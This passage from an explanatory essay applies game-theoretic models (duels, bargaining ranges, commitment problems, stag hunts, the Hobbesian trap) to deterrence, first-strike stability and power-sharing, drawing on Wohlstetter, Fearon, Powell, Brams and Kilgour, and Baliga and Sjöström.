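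The difference is even greater when both sides shoot accurately, as when *p* = *q* = 0.8. In a sequential exchange, whichever side fires first can expect at least 80 percent of the prize. No division gives both sides that much, so every deal fails. In a simultaneous exchange, both sides are eliminated in the first round with probability 0.64, and neither can expect more than a sixth of the prize from fighting, so any deal that gives each side at least 17 percent is stable.

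| Each side's chance of eliminating the other | Sequential exchange: damage per fruitless round needed for an equal split | Simultaneous exchange: values of *a* that hold with no damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 18% | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 0.8 | no amount is enough | 0.17 to 0.83 |

When two sides shoot in turn, high accuracy is dangerous because a first shot that hits prevents the reply. Q's accuracy protects Q only when P misses, and an accurate P seldom misses. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) compared two nuclear powers in this position to gunfighters in an old Western, each of whom can hope to survive only by shooting first. If Q can always reply, P's accuracy no longer protects P from retaliation, and each improvement in Q's accuracy makes an attack on Q less attractive.

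In the simultaneous model, P does not attack if *q* is at least 1 − *a*, however accurate P's own shot is. For example, a party with 60 percent of the prize will not attack a partner whose return shot has at least a 40 percent chance of eliminating it. When only one side is accurate, that side has more reason to attack. With *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.1 and no damage, P can expect about 88 percent of the prize from fighting and will not accept a smaller share.

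The simultaneous exchange also removes the first-strike advantage, because both shots land whoever fires first. Damage alone does not remove it. In a sequential exchange with *p* = *q* = 0.3 and half the prize lost in each fruitless round, P still expects 0.40 from a war if it fires first and 0.28 if Q does.

### How certain must retaliation be?

Real forces usually lie somewhere between these two models. Suppose that a party that takes a fatal hit still gets its shot off with probability *k*, so that *k* = 0 is the sequential exchange and *k* = 1 the simultaneous one. P's value from firing first is then *p*(1 − *kq*)/(1 − *ms*). If fighting does no damage, so that *s* = 1, both parties can be content only if

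*p*(1 − *kq*) + *q*(1 − *kp*) ≤ *p* + *q* − *pq*.

The other terms cancel, leaving only the requirement that *k*, the chance that a party that has just lost fires back, be at least one half. If it is, some division of the prize is stable, whatever the two sides' accuracies. Any damage from the fighting lowers the required chance.

For a nuclear power, *k* depends on whether its weapons survive, whether the order to fire gets through and whether anyone is willing to carry it out. Willingness is a difficulty in the model because an eliminated party gets nothing whether or not it fires back. Brams and Kilgour acknowledge that mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked, was never entirely assured. Failures of command or political will could have stopped the retaliation.

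A faction in a power-sharing government can raise *k* without buying weapons. If its commanders all live in the capital and only the leader can give orders, its partner can end its capacity to respond with one night of arrests. That capacity is much harder to destroy if the faction keeps some brigades in its home region under a deputy with standing instructions to retaliate. The partner has to know about those instructions, because it decides whether to strike based on its own estimate of *k*.

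Brams and Kilgour think terrorists are hard to deter because they are difficult to find and have few targets worth hitting. A government that strikes back heavily may lose its own public's support and so help the terrorists. Brams and Kilgour recommend cutting off the terrorists' money and popular support, though they admit this is hard to do. Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked, which is a problem for states that fear covert sabotage of their AI projects.

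### Fast triggers and hidden submarines

The superpowers had two main ways to ensure they could reply to a first strike. One was launch on warning, in which a country fires its missiles when its sensors detect an attack, before the incoming warheads arrive. Brams and Kilgour see this as a practical version of the simultaneous exchange, provided that intelligence and surveillance are good. The other was to put missiles on submarines that the enemy could not find. With this second-strike capability, both sides' missiles still land, though the reply may come hours after the attack.

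The obvious objection to launch on warning is that it can lead to a mistaken launch. The models leave out accidental launches and misread radar screens, so in them a faster response has only benefits. Wohlstetter wrote that keeping forces more alert, dispersed and mobile makes a deliberate attack less likely but raises the risk of an unintended war. He listed as possible causes mechanical failures, unstable individuals low in the chain of command, and governments that misjudge ambiguous signals. False alarms can also lead to war by frightening an adversary.

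Small annual risks add up. If launch on warning carried a 1 percent chance per year of a mistaken launch, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 39 percent. The policy would be worth having only if it reduced the danger of deliberate attack by more than the danger it added through mistakes.

Brams and Kilgour concede that a hair trigger risks accidental firing, but they maintain that it strengthens deterrence. They also think that each superpower's ability to retaliate quickly arguably helped to keep the peace, despite Wohlstetter's warnings. Their argument addresses only deliberate attack. It does not show that the total risk of war fell, and they offer no estimate of the accident rate. Submarines are a much better answer to the risk of accidents, because a country that can still retaliate after an attack need not fire on a warning. Wohlstetter likewise thought that a protected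 retaliatory force gave both powers every reason to make accidents less likely.

The US Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure shows how a force can be both alert and cautious. On a serious but uncertain warning, bombers took off, then returned to base unless they received a specific order to continue. If the radio failed after a false alarm, the crews came home. Had the bombers instead continued unless recalled, a single crew that missed the message could have started a war. Wohlstetter thought repeated false alarms would eventually make this almost certain. Missiles could not be called back after launch, so he expected leaders to demand much clearer evidence before launching one.

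Wohlstetter listed six hurdles, all of which a force must clear to retaliate: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy the target. He expected submarines to survive attacks well but to have severe difficulty with communications, because an enemy could jam long-distance signals or destroy the centres that sent them.

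Leaders might have only a few minutes between detecting a launch and the arrival of the warheads, according to *The Evolving Context for Deterrence*, a paper from JAPCC, a military research centre that works with NATO. Hypersonic weapons shorten that time further, especially in Europe. The paper suggests that the only workable answer may be a secure second-strike force, which would give leaders time to find out whether the weapons that hit them were conventional or nuclear.

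### How analysts measured first-strike stability

Cold War analysts needed to compare particular missile forces, and *p* and *q* were too crude for that. Most of them simulated a nuclear war twice, once with each side striking first, and compared the results. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a set of university course notes, gives the basic measure, which is a country's penalty for waiting. This is the damage the country would suffer if its enemy struck first, minus the damage it would suffer from retaliation if it struck first itself. A country with a large penalty would be strongly tempted to strike first in a crisis.

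In *Stability*, an early top-secret American study since declassified, McRae, Lowry and Samson (1958) assumed that a rational aggressor attacks only if it can do a critical level of damage to the enemy's cities while keeping the damage to its own below another critical level. A situation is most dangerous if each country could do this by striking first, because each then has both an opportunity to attack and a reason to fear the other. It is safest if the attacker would suffer critical damage without inflicting it. The three thought the most likely goal for the early 1960s was a balance in which any war would do critical damage to both countries.

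McRae and colleagues found that better missiles reduce stability unless missile bases, shelters and defences improve at the same pace. This matches the sequential model, in which more accurate shooting makes deals harder to keep. They estimated that fewer than 100 second-generation Soviet missiles could destroy the United States beyond recovery if they reached their targets. Without almost perfect arms control or an effective missile defence, they thought stability would at best rest on fear of mutual annihilation.

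Thirty years later, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, compared how much a country would lose by striking first with how much it could lose by waiting and risking an enemy first strike. They did not find the forces of the time unduly unstable, but they warned that simply cutting the number of weapons would do little for stability and could reduce it, because the types of weapons and how countries base them matter more than the total.

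Canavan (2001), in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, turned the comparison into an index. The cost of war to a country in his model is

(damage to itself + *L* × damage it wanted to inflict but did not) / (1 + *L*),

where *L* measures how aggressive the country is. Canavan calculates this cost when the country strikes first, *C*₁, and when it strikes second, *C*₂. The index is *C*₁/*C*₂. A value near 1 means that the order hardly matters, and a low value means that going first is much better. Multiplying the two countries' indices gives a measure for the pair.

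In Canavan's main example, each country has 500 missiles that an attack could destroy and 250 that would survive, and the survivable ones carry two warheads each. As he adds warheads to the vulnerable missiles, the index falls to roughly 0.6 at about three per missile. Doing nothing carries a penalty of about 0.38 because the country inflicts no damage, though it also suffers none. Beyond about 3.5 warheads per vulnerable missile, striking first carries a lower penalty than doing nothing.

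Even so, Canavan's countries may avoid a crisis because neither can be sure of striking first. With five warheads on each vulnerable missile, striking first brings a loss of 0.33 and striking second a loss of 0.74. If each country has an even chance of going first, the average loss is about 0.54, which is worse than doing nothing. A country would have to be about 88 percent sure of striking first before a confrontation looked worthwhile.

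The index is less objective than it looks, because it adds damage that one country suffers to damage that another escapes. Canavan defends this mainly by arguing that the results are plausible and don't depend too much on *L*. Chrzanowski (1991), in *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability*, cautions that such models address only a narrow class of questions and need many assumptions about alert rates, prompt launches and targets. He considers their detailed results less important than the rather obvious lesson that countries should base their forces where they can survive. These indices are useful for seeing which changes to a force make the number worse, but not for identifying a threshold for war.

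Extra warheads on vulnerable missiles make the index worse because they make each missile a better target. Suppose that one incoming warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying a missile in its silo, and two have a 96 percent chance. An attacker who fires two warheads at a missile carrying ten can expect to destroy 9.6 warheads. If the missile carries only one, the attacker can expect to destroy 0.96, and so uses up its own arsenal faster than its victim's. The US government used this reasoning in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, which supported reducing American land-based missiles to one warhead each to weaken the incentive to strike first (Carnegie Endowment 2013).

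Chrzanowski thought the Soviet SS-18 and SS-24 missiles were the most serious weak point of this kind in the 1990s, because 200 to 250 silos might hold 2,000 to 2,500 warheads. In a crisis, Soviet leaders might have wanted to fire these missiles before losing them. He did not think the danger was great, because the Soviet Union could still have devastated the United States with its other weapons, so Washington had little reason to attack the silos.

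Missile defences can also weaken deterrence. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide defences generally erode first-strike stability when they compete with the other side's missiles, though a small system against accidental launches might not. A defence that a full attack would overwhelm may still stop the few missiles that survive a first strike. In the duel, this corresponds to a lower chance that the return shot hits, which makes shooting first more attractive.

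### Counting weapons instead of survivors

A balance of force depends on how many weapons would survive a first strike, but people often count only how many each side has. Wohlstetter criticized an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had argued that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would make aggression a folly even if the Russians had 10,000 warheads, each with its own missile. Rovere assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets, but Wohlstetter calculated that a bomber on the ground, even in a very strong shelter, would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving an attack on that scale.

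Building more of the same weapons is an expensive way to correct this. In one of Wohlstetter's examples, a missile that cost perhaps 16 million dollars could destroy a bomber squadron that cost half a billion over five years. Even allowing for missiles that fail or miss, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a commentary on his article, agreed that the forces left after an attack are what count, but insisted that American strength had to be overwhelming. A much larger bomber force doesn't help much if it sits on the same few runways, and it gives the other side more to fear.

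A country might have 1,000 warheads on 100 missiles in known silos, while its rival has 200 warheads on submarines at sea. If a surprise attack would destroy 95 percent of the silos and none of the submarines, the first country could retaliate with 50 warheads and the second with all 200. Although the first country has five times as many warheads, it is the one with a reason to shoot early.

Some weapons undermine deterrence. The United States was preparing to station Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, where Soviet forces could hit them with almost no warning. Wohlstetter saw that missiles near the enemy could be very effective in a surprise attack even if they could not survive one. The Soviet Union might reasonably have read them as a sign that the United States meant to strike first, and he thought such a force would tend to provoke a war instead of deterring one.

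## Is there a division of power that both sides will keep?

The more a war would harm two parties, the more ways they have to divide what they dispute peacefully. Whether a particular division lasts depends on how closely it matches their relative strength and how much either would gain by striking first. A deal that both currently accept can also fail because one of them expects to become weaker.

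### Why a costly war leaves room for a deal

In one of Fearon's examples, two people are dividing $100. Either can insist on a fight that costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. The bargaining range runs from $30 to $70, and its $40 width equals the total cost of the fight.

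The same reasoning applies to two states, A and B, dividing a prize of 1. A's share *a* can lie between A's chance of winning minus A's cost of war and A's chance of winning plus B's cost. Unequal strength moves this range but doesn't remove it. If A would win nine wars out of ten and a war would cost each side 0.1, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.

The argument depends on the two sides agreeing on the odds. If each is certain of victory, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy both. The argument also depends on the prize being divisible, and some parts of a power-sharing government, such as the presidency, are not. Fearon thinks side payments, rotation or a lottery could usually solve this problem in principle, and he mentions that Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. In practice people may refuse. He notes that in the dispute over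 which prince should take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian war, probably nobody thought of proposing that the candidates take turns.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that wars over an indivisible prize result from a commitment problem, not from the indivisibility itself. Two sides that would each win a war half the time could instead toss a coin for the presidency, which would give them the same odds without the destruction. They can't rely on the toss because the loser would still have an army and might prefer to fight.

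### What a first-strike advantage does to the range

Fearon then lets the odds depend on who attacks first. Let *p*_f be A's chance of winning the war if A strikes first, and *p*_s its chance if B does. Both refer to the whole war, whereas the elimination probabilities *p* and *q* refer to a single strike. The costs of war to A and B are *c*_A and *c*_B.

A holds its fire if *a* is at least *p*_f − *c*_A. B wins with probability 1 − *p*_s if it strikes first, so it holds its fire if 1 − *a* is at least 1 − *p*_s − *c*_B, which means that *a* can be no more than *p*_s + *c*_B. Some division satisfies both only if

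*p*_f − *p*_s ≤ *c*_A + *c*_B.

Suppose that A wins with probability 0.60 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does, and that each side loses 0.1 of the total value by fighting. A needs a share of at least 0.50, and B will let A have at most 0.55, so only a narrow range of deals is stable. If a new missile raises A's chance of winning with a first strike to 0.70, A needs at least 0.60 while B's limit is still 0.55, so no deal is stable.

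Both sides would still be better off sharing than fighting. Suppose they try *a* = 0.58 and A would win with probability 0.575 if both attacked at once. A war that both start is worth 0.475 to A and 0.325 to B, less than the 0.58 and 0.42 they get by sharing. But each could gain by attacking while the other stayed peaceful, since A would get 0.60 and B would get 0.45. Each would agree to a ban on attacks if someone could enforce it.

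The duel in Model I is the special case in which neither side loses anything by attacking. Firing first instead of second raises a party's expected share by *pq*, which replaces *p*_f − *p*_s in the inequality. The other side of the inequality is zero, so the condition fails whenever both parties have some chance of hitting. Small losses from attacking could open a range. With *p* = *q* = 0.3, *pq* is 0.09, so an equal split would just hold if each side lost 4.5 percent of the prize by attacking.

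Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often eliminate the bargaining range by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons before the crisis. He thinks these advantages more likely narrow the range, which makes other problems harder to solve. He also points out that some "offensive" weapons may make war less likely. If they increase the chances of both total victory and total defeat without favouring whoever moves first, states that care most about survival will find war less attractive.

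### Matching shares to strength

If moving first brings no advantage, the safest rule is to give each side a share equal to its chance of winning a war. Baliga and Sjöström show that this division makes both sides better off than war would, and that neither then needs a treaty to hold it back. A side with a 70 percent chance of winning gets 70 percent of the prize for certain, whereas war would give it the same share on average, minus the losses from fighting.

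When the parties fire in turn, the corresponding rule is to divide the prize in the ratio of *p* to *q*. In Brams and Kilgour's model, this division needs the least damage to be stable. Suppose that P has a 40 percent chance of eliminating Q with one shot and Q has a 20 percent chance of eliminating P. If P holds two thirds of the prize, both sides hold their fire when an exchange in which both miss destroys at least about 17 percent of it. An equal split requires about 58 percent. If P holds only a third, no amount of damage will deter it, because its first shot gives it a 40 percent chance of winning everything.

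Guaranteed retaliation loosens the rule but doesn't remove it. Suppose the chances of hitting stay at 40 and 20 percent, but each side always gets to fire, even if the other's shot is fatal. If fighting does no damage, P can expect about 62 percent of the prize from a war and Q about 23 percent. Any share for P between 62 and 77 percent is then stable, but an equal split still isn't.

Mediators often favour equal shares because they look fair, but going by these numbers, equality can be dangerous when one side is much stronger. A settlement that gives the stronger side more rewards it for having more guns, and many people will see it that way.

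*A Theory of Power Wars* (Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, 2019) treats a mismatch between political and military power as the main cause of war. In the model, a side's military power is its chance of winning a war, and its political power is the share of the prize it receives in peacetime. The cost of war is a random amount between zero and the whole prize. If neither side looks ahead, only a side whose political power is smaller than its military power ever attacks, and the chance of war equals the difference between the two. For example, a side with half the military power and a fifth of the political power attacks 30 percent of the time, while two sides that split both kinds of power 80:20 never fight.

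The probability of war equals the mismatch exactly because of how Herrera and colleagues draw the cost of war, so 30 percent is not a forecast. The proportional rule also weakens when the parties look ahead. In this model, the loser of a war survives, but both kinds of power shift towards the winner. Suppose A has 80 percent of each, a war would move 0.1 of each to the winner, and A cares as much about the next period as about this one. Even if A already receives its full proportional share, it can expect a war to add 0.06 to its income next period, so it will attack if the war costs less than that.

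### When one side expects to be weaker

A division that matches the two sides' strength this year may be far from matching it next year. Suppose A and B divide an income of 1 every year for ten years and value all years equally. A would win a war with probability 0.6 this year, but only 0.3 from next year onward. War destroys a fifth of the income still to come, and the winner keeps the rest.

If A fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, and B can expect 3.2. An even split for ten years would give each side 5, so both would do better than by fighting. But B will not keep to an even split. From next year, a war over the remaining nine years is worth only 0.3 × 7.2 = 2.16 to A, or 0.24 a year. If B offers slightly more than that and refuses to negotiate, A will accept.

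B can try to compensate A in advance, but the most it can give A this year is this year's entire prize. The best peace B can credibly offer is therefore worth 1 + 2.16 = 3.16 to A, so A attacks.

The example doesn't require B to be hostile or A to misjudge B. Fearon says that two sides can agree completely about their strength, understand each other's motives, and still fight. His example is Russia before 1914, which might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans so that Austria and Germany wouldn't attack while they were still strong enough. But once Russia was stronger, it would have been tempted to pursue a more assertive policy, and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon doesn't think this reasoning alone caused the war, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

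The figure of 3.16 depends on B setting the terms from next year. If A sets them instead, B will accept anything at least as good as war, which is worth 0.7 × 7.2 = 5.04 to it. This leaves A with 3.96 over the nine years. Peace is then worth up to 4.96 to A, slightly more than fighting. Fearon describes the declining side as having a commitment problem of its own, because if A could bind itself to fight next year unless it got good terms, it would not need to fight now.

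| A's chance of winning from next year | Fighting now | Best peace if B sets later terms | Best peace if A sets later terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4.80 | 4.60 | 6.40 |
| 0.3 | 4.80 | 3.16 | 4.96 |
| 0.2 | 4.80 | 2.44 | 4.24 |

If A's chance falls to 0.2, A attacks no matter who sets the terms. If it falls to 0.3, a stable peace is possible, but only if A has a strong bargaining position in next year's negotiations, such as from a mediator who favours it or a veto over the budget.

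The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If A's chance fell by 0.05 a year until it reached 0.3, B could keep A content by giving it 84 percent of the first year's prize and a gradually smaller share afterward. A sudden shift is harder to manage when the future is long, because B can still hand over only one year's income before the balance changes. If A's chance suddenly falls to 0.3 and more than 14 years are at stake, A attacks even if it will set the later terms.

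### The mechanism that preemptive and preventive wars share

Powell states this as a general rule. The surplus from peace is the total prize minus the sum of what each side could secure by fighting now. If the amount the rising side could secure by fighting is about to increase by more than this surplus, no credible deal will prevent a war.

In the ten-year case, the surplus is 10 − 4.8 − 3.2 = 2. If A's chance falls to 0.3, B's war value rises by 1.84, from 3.2 to 5.04. This is just less than the surplus, so a deal is possible. If A's chance falls to 0.2 instead, the increase is 2.56, which exceeds the surplus, so no deal will hold.

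Powell shows that preemptive wars follow the same rule. A party that pauses to negotiate gives its rival a chance to attack first. In the missile example, A would win with probability 0.70 if it struck now and 0.45 if it waited and B struck. If A chooses to talk, it is in a similar position to a party that expects to weaken suddenly, except that the pause causes the loss of strength, rather than economic growth or a new weapon.

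Concessions that increase the recipient's strength have the same effect, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to secure peace by making them. In Powell's account, all three situations depend on how large and sudden the shift in power is relative to what war would destroy. An analyst can therefore assess any proposed term of a settlement by how much, and how quickly, it would change each side's prospects in a war.

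### When a party chooses to shift the balance

Neither side controls B's growing strength in the ten-year case. But most large and rapid shifts in power happen because someone chooses them, as when a state decides to build a bomb or a faction decides to import drones. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that this element of choice changes the explanation of preventive war.

If A can see B preparing weapons, A can threaten to attack before they are ready. B then has no reason to start, since it would suffer a war and never get the weapons, so peace holds. Preventive war therefore requires some uncertainty about whether the rival is arming. If B can arm in secret, it may hope to finish before A finds out, and A, knowing this, may attack without proof that B is arming.

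Suppose A and B are splitting the prize equally for ten years, and A's chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.3 only if B is secretly arming. By not attacking, A gets 5 if B is not arming and 2.66 if it is (0.5 this year and 2.16 afterwards). Attacking now is worth 4.8, so A attacks if it thinks the chance that B is arming is more than about 9 percent. If A attacked every time its estimate reached 10 percent, and its estimates were accurate, nine out of ten of its attacks would hit a rival that was not arming.

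Debs and Monteiro find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely a state is to launch one against an innocent target. A state that expects an easy and decisive victory loses little by acting on poor evidence. Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

Better inspection would help, and so would giving the suspicious side a larger share. If A received 55 percent of the prize in the example, it would not attack until it thought there was about a 25 percent chance that B was arming. Suspicion can still lead to an attack when the suspected change is very large and hard to observe, as a secret lead in AI might be.

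### Moving revenue from one side to the other

When a bargaining range exists but the current split lies outside it, the side that holds too much can fix the problem by giving some of its share to the other. In the example with a range from 0.50 to 0.55, A has reason to attack if it holds only 0.45. B can remove that reason by giving A between 5 and 10 percent of the prize, and should want to, since it would lose more in a war.

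A transfer to one side can fail to benefit the person who decides whether that side fights. Powell describes a leader who is more likely to stay in office after a victory than after a compromise. The leader's domestic rivals could promise to look after him if he made peace, but they could break that promise once they took over. He may choose war even though his side as a whole would do better with the deal. In a power-sharing government, extra oil revenue for a region may do little to reassure a commander who expects to lose control of the money.

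More than one group may also claim a share of power. Herrera and colleagues cite the Houthis in Yemen, whose military strength exceeded their share of political power when they began a civil war in 2014. The government also faced southern separatists, and concessions to either group would have upset the other.

The worst failure occurs when the transfer itself pays for weapons. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave, only for them to come back for more. In their model, B's chance of winning a war is 0.5 plus a constant times its share of the prize. For example, the constant could be 0.4, the cost of war 0.1 for each side and B's initial share 0.1.

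B would now win with probability 0.54, so war is worth 0.44 to it. A might offer 0.44, but with that share B would win with probability 0.676, and war would be worth about 0.58. Each increase in the offer raises the amount that B can demand, until B has two thirds of the prize and A has one third. A can expect 0.36 from fighting immediately, so it fights rather than begin making concessions. If the constant were 0.3, B would be satisfied with about 57 percent, and A would rather concede that much than fight.

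The form of a payment therefore matters. Paying teachers' salaries in B's region strengthens B's army less than giving cash to its commanders, provided that B can't move its own money from teachers to troops.

### Paying in stages

A can sometimes escape the trap by increasing B's share gradually. In Baliga and Sjöström's version, A offers B a slightly larger share each year, and B agrees to stay peaceful until the next offer. At every step, B expects to gain as much by waiting for later increases as by attacking.

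Suppose the constant is again 0.4, next year's income is worth 90 percent of this year's, and a war costs each side a tenth of the value of all future income. B's share rises from 10 percent to about 17 percent in the first year, 38 percent by the fifth and 53 percent by the tenth, and it approaches two thirds. A eventually gives up about as much as in the one-off deal it would have rejected, but it keeps a larger share for many years first. B has to keep its side of the bargain for only a short time after each payment. Even that promise may be unnecessary if B takes a year to turn new income into soldiers.

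Making concessions in stages fails when even a small one makes the recipient much stronger. Control of a mountain pass can do this, as can control of the Golan Heights, an example both Fearon and Powell use. Half a pass may be worth nothing, so the pass can't be handed over gradually. In an earlier model by Fearon, any jump in strength could cause a war between sufficiently patient states. Powell traces this result to the assumption that war causes a fixed loss, which becomes trivial compared with a long future. If war instead destroys a fixed fraction *d* of the prize, war is certain only if the recipient's chance of winning jumps by at least *d*/(1 − *d*). If war destroys a fifth of the prize, that is a jump of 25 percentage points, which few hills or rivers would provide.

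Fear of such a jump can be enough to prevent a deal. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon offers this as a possible case of the commitment problem, and adds that each side's private information also made the bargaining harder.

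Ending a civil war often requires this kind of jump. Baliga and Sjöström cite the political scientist Barbara Walter's observation that the two sides in a civil war, unlike two states, cannot keep separate armies if they settle, so the rebels lose most of their bargaining power at once. Disarming in stages, with a ministry or a share of revenue in return for each stage, makes each jump smaller. But once the rebels give up their last brigade, they have no way to enforce the government's final concession.

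### Guarantees from outsiders

An outside power can widen the range of stable divisions by punishing whichever side attacks. In the missile example, the gap between *p*_f and *p*_s was 0.25 and the combined costs of war were 0.2, so no deal could hold. If both sides expect a guarantor to take a further 0.05 from an attacker, A needs at least 0.55 and B will let A have up to 0.60, so any share for A between those figures is stable.

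The effect of a penalty depends on the punishment that the parties expect. If they think the guarantor will act only half the time, the penalty must be 0.1 to have the same effect. Baliga and Sjöström note that a promise to resist aggression is itself an incomplete contract, since nobody can specify a response to every contingency, and a reluctant guarantor can usually find a loophole.

A guarantee with an end date can also create the problem it was meant to solve. If peacekeepers are due to leave in two years, the side they protect can expect a sudden loss of strength, like A in the ten-year case, and may prefer to fight before the peacekeepers go. A gradual withdrawal would give the other side more time to offer compensation.

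### Limits on arms

In the ten-year case, B could avoid a war by giving up some of its coming strength. If B will set the later terms, it must leave A with at least a 53 percent chance of winning, which means giving up about three quarters of its expected gain. B may still find this worthwhile, because it would probably lose far more in a war now. But the limit has to be hard to reverse, because a promise to leave new weapons in storage is reliable only if B will still have good reason to keep them there next year.

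Limits can also reduce the advantage of striking first. If two duellists each cut their chance of eliminating the other from 30 percent to 15 percent, the product of those chances, *pq*, falls from 0.09 to about 0.02, and much smaller losses from attacking are enough to make some division stable. Secret cheating brings back the problem that Debs and Monteiro describe, so such limits need inspections that both sides trust.

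Peace is also more attractive when armies cost less. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorial government. In the ten-year case, peace saves 2 units that a war would destroy. If A and B together had to spend 0.2 a year on arms to keep that peace, and the winner of a war could stop spending, the arms would use up the entire saving over the ten years.

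Disarming only the stronger side can make a deal less stable. When P has a 40 percent chance of eliminating Q, Q has a 20 percent chance of eliminating P, and P holds two thirds of the prize, damage of about 17 percent is enough to keep the peace. If a treaty cuts P's chance to 20 percent without changing the shares, Q has more reason to attack, and the damage needed rises to about 38 percent. If the treaty also splits the prize equally, about 6 percent is enough.

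## When fear of the other side's intentions triggers an attack

When a division of power lies inside the bargaining range, neither party gains by attacking a peaceful partner. They can still fight, because neither knows what the other intends. Suppose two commanders each value peace at 5, attacking an unready rival at 4, a war that both start at 2, and being attacked by surprise at 0.

| | Rival holds fire | Rival attacks |
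| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold fire | 5 | 0 |
| Attack | 4 | 2 |

It is an equilibrium for both sides to hold fire, and also for both to attack. If the rival attacks with probability *x*, holding fire is worth 5(1 − *x*) and attacking is worth 4(1 − *x*) + 2*x*, so attacking is better once *x* exceeds one third. The threshold is below one half because failing to attack a hostile rival loses 2, while attacking a peaceful one loses 1.

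Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they trust each other to stay, and who otherwise settle for rabbits. Showing strength in a stag hunt is dangerous because it raises the rival's estimate of *x*. In the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, showing strength can make the rival back down. Baliga and Sjöström explain that fear triggers aggression in a stag hunt, while a lack of fear triggers it in chicken. An adviser who mistakes a stag hunt for chicken may therefore recommend threats that start a war.

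### Schelling's burglar

Schelling imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both want the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar wants to shoot, and so on.

In Schelling's first model, these layers of suspicion could not turn a small temptation into a reason to attack. Fear either added nothing to the danger or made war certain. Each party had a fixed chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and both parties knew both chances. Suppose each chance is 10 percent in the game above. That is less than one third, so neither commander chooses to attack, and each knows that the other has reached the same conclusion. The chance that somebody attacks is 19 percent, all of it from the two original risks. If one commander's chance is instead 40 percent,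 the other will attack in self-defence, and the first, foreseeing this, will attack too.

If a householder and a burglar might each shoot out of nervousness, each one's nervousness frightens the other, and the chance of a shot rises each time. Schelling showed that even a calculating government can behave this way if it relies on an imperfect warning system. Such a system can miss real bombers or mistake seagulls for them, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A government that fears a surprise attack will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to launch on a false alarm. This puts its rival in more danger, so the rival lowers its own standard of evidence too.

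For example, each side's chance of a mistaken launch might be 2 percent plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances would settle at 4 percent, double the original risk. If each side added nine tenths of the other's chance instead of half, they would settle at 20 percent. In Schelling's model, the chances settle only if the two sides' fractions, multiplied together, come to less than 1, so a calm party can partly offset a nervous one.

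### How a few committed attackers can frighten everyone

Each of Schelling's commanders knows how likely the other is to attack irrationally. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each party knows its own reluctance to attack but can only guess at its rival's. A few parties are committed attackers, who would attack even a peaceful rival. The others are security-seekers, who want to do whatever the rival does.

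One change to the game above shows how this works. Let *t* be the amount a party would lose by attacking a peaceful rival. Attacking is then worth 5 − *t* if the rival holds fire and 3 − *t* if it attacks, so *t* = 1 gives the original numbers. A party attacks when 3*x* is greater than *t*. Suppose that *t* is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.4 and 2.8, and that each party knows only its own *t*.

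1. Parties with a negative *t* attack whatever they expect. They make up 12.5 percent of the possible rivals.

2. Every party therefore faces at least a 12.5 percent chance of attack. That is enough to make anyone with a *t* below 0.375 attack, which raises the share of attackers to 24 percent.

3. A 24 percent chance of attack frightens parties with a *t* of up to about 0.73, and the share rises to 35 percent.

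4. The same reasoning raises it to 46 percent, then 55, and so on. Ten steps after the first, even the most reluctant party attacks.

Each party can reason through all these steps before anyone moves a soldier. War is certain, even though seven in eight parties would have preferred to keep the peace with a peaceful rival. Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that people have to suspect everyone because they cannot tell the wicked from the righteous. They prove that, under certain conditions, war is certain even if committed attackers are extremely rare.

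First, there must be some committed attackers. Second, even the most reluctant party must prefer attacking to waiting if it is sure the rival will attack, which requires a first-strike advantage. Third, the parties' reluctance must vary widely, without large clusters. In this example, the range of *t* must exceed 3, the sum of what a party loses by attacking a peaceful rival and what it loses by waiting when the rival is hostile.

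If 2 percent of parties are committed attackers and all the others have a *t* of 1, the cascade never starts, because a 2 percent risk of being attacked is too small to make the others attack. The cascade can also stop partway if some parties are extremely reluctant to attack. If *t* ranges from −0.4 to 4, the share of attackers stops rising at about 29 percent, and the chance of war is about one half.

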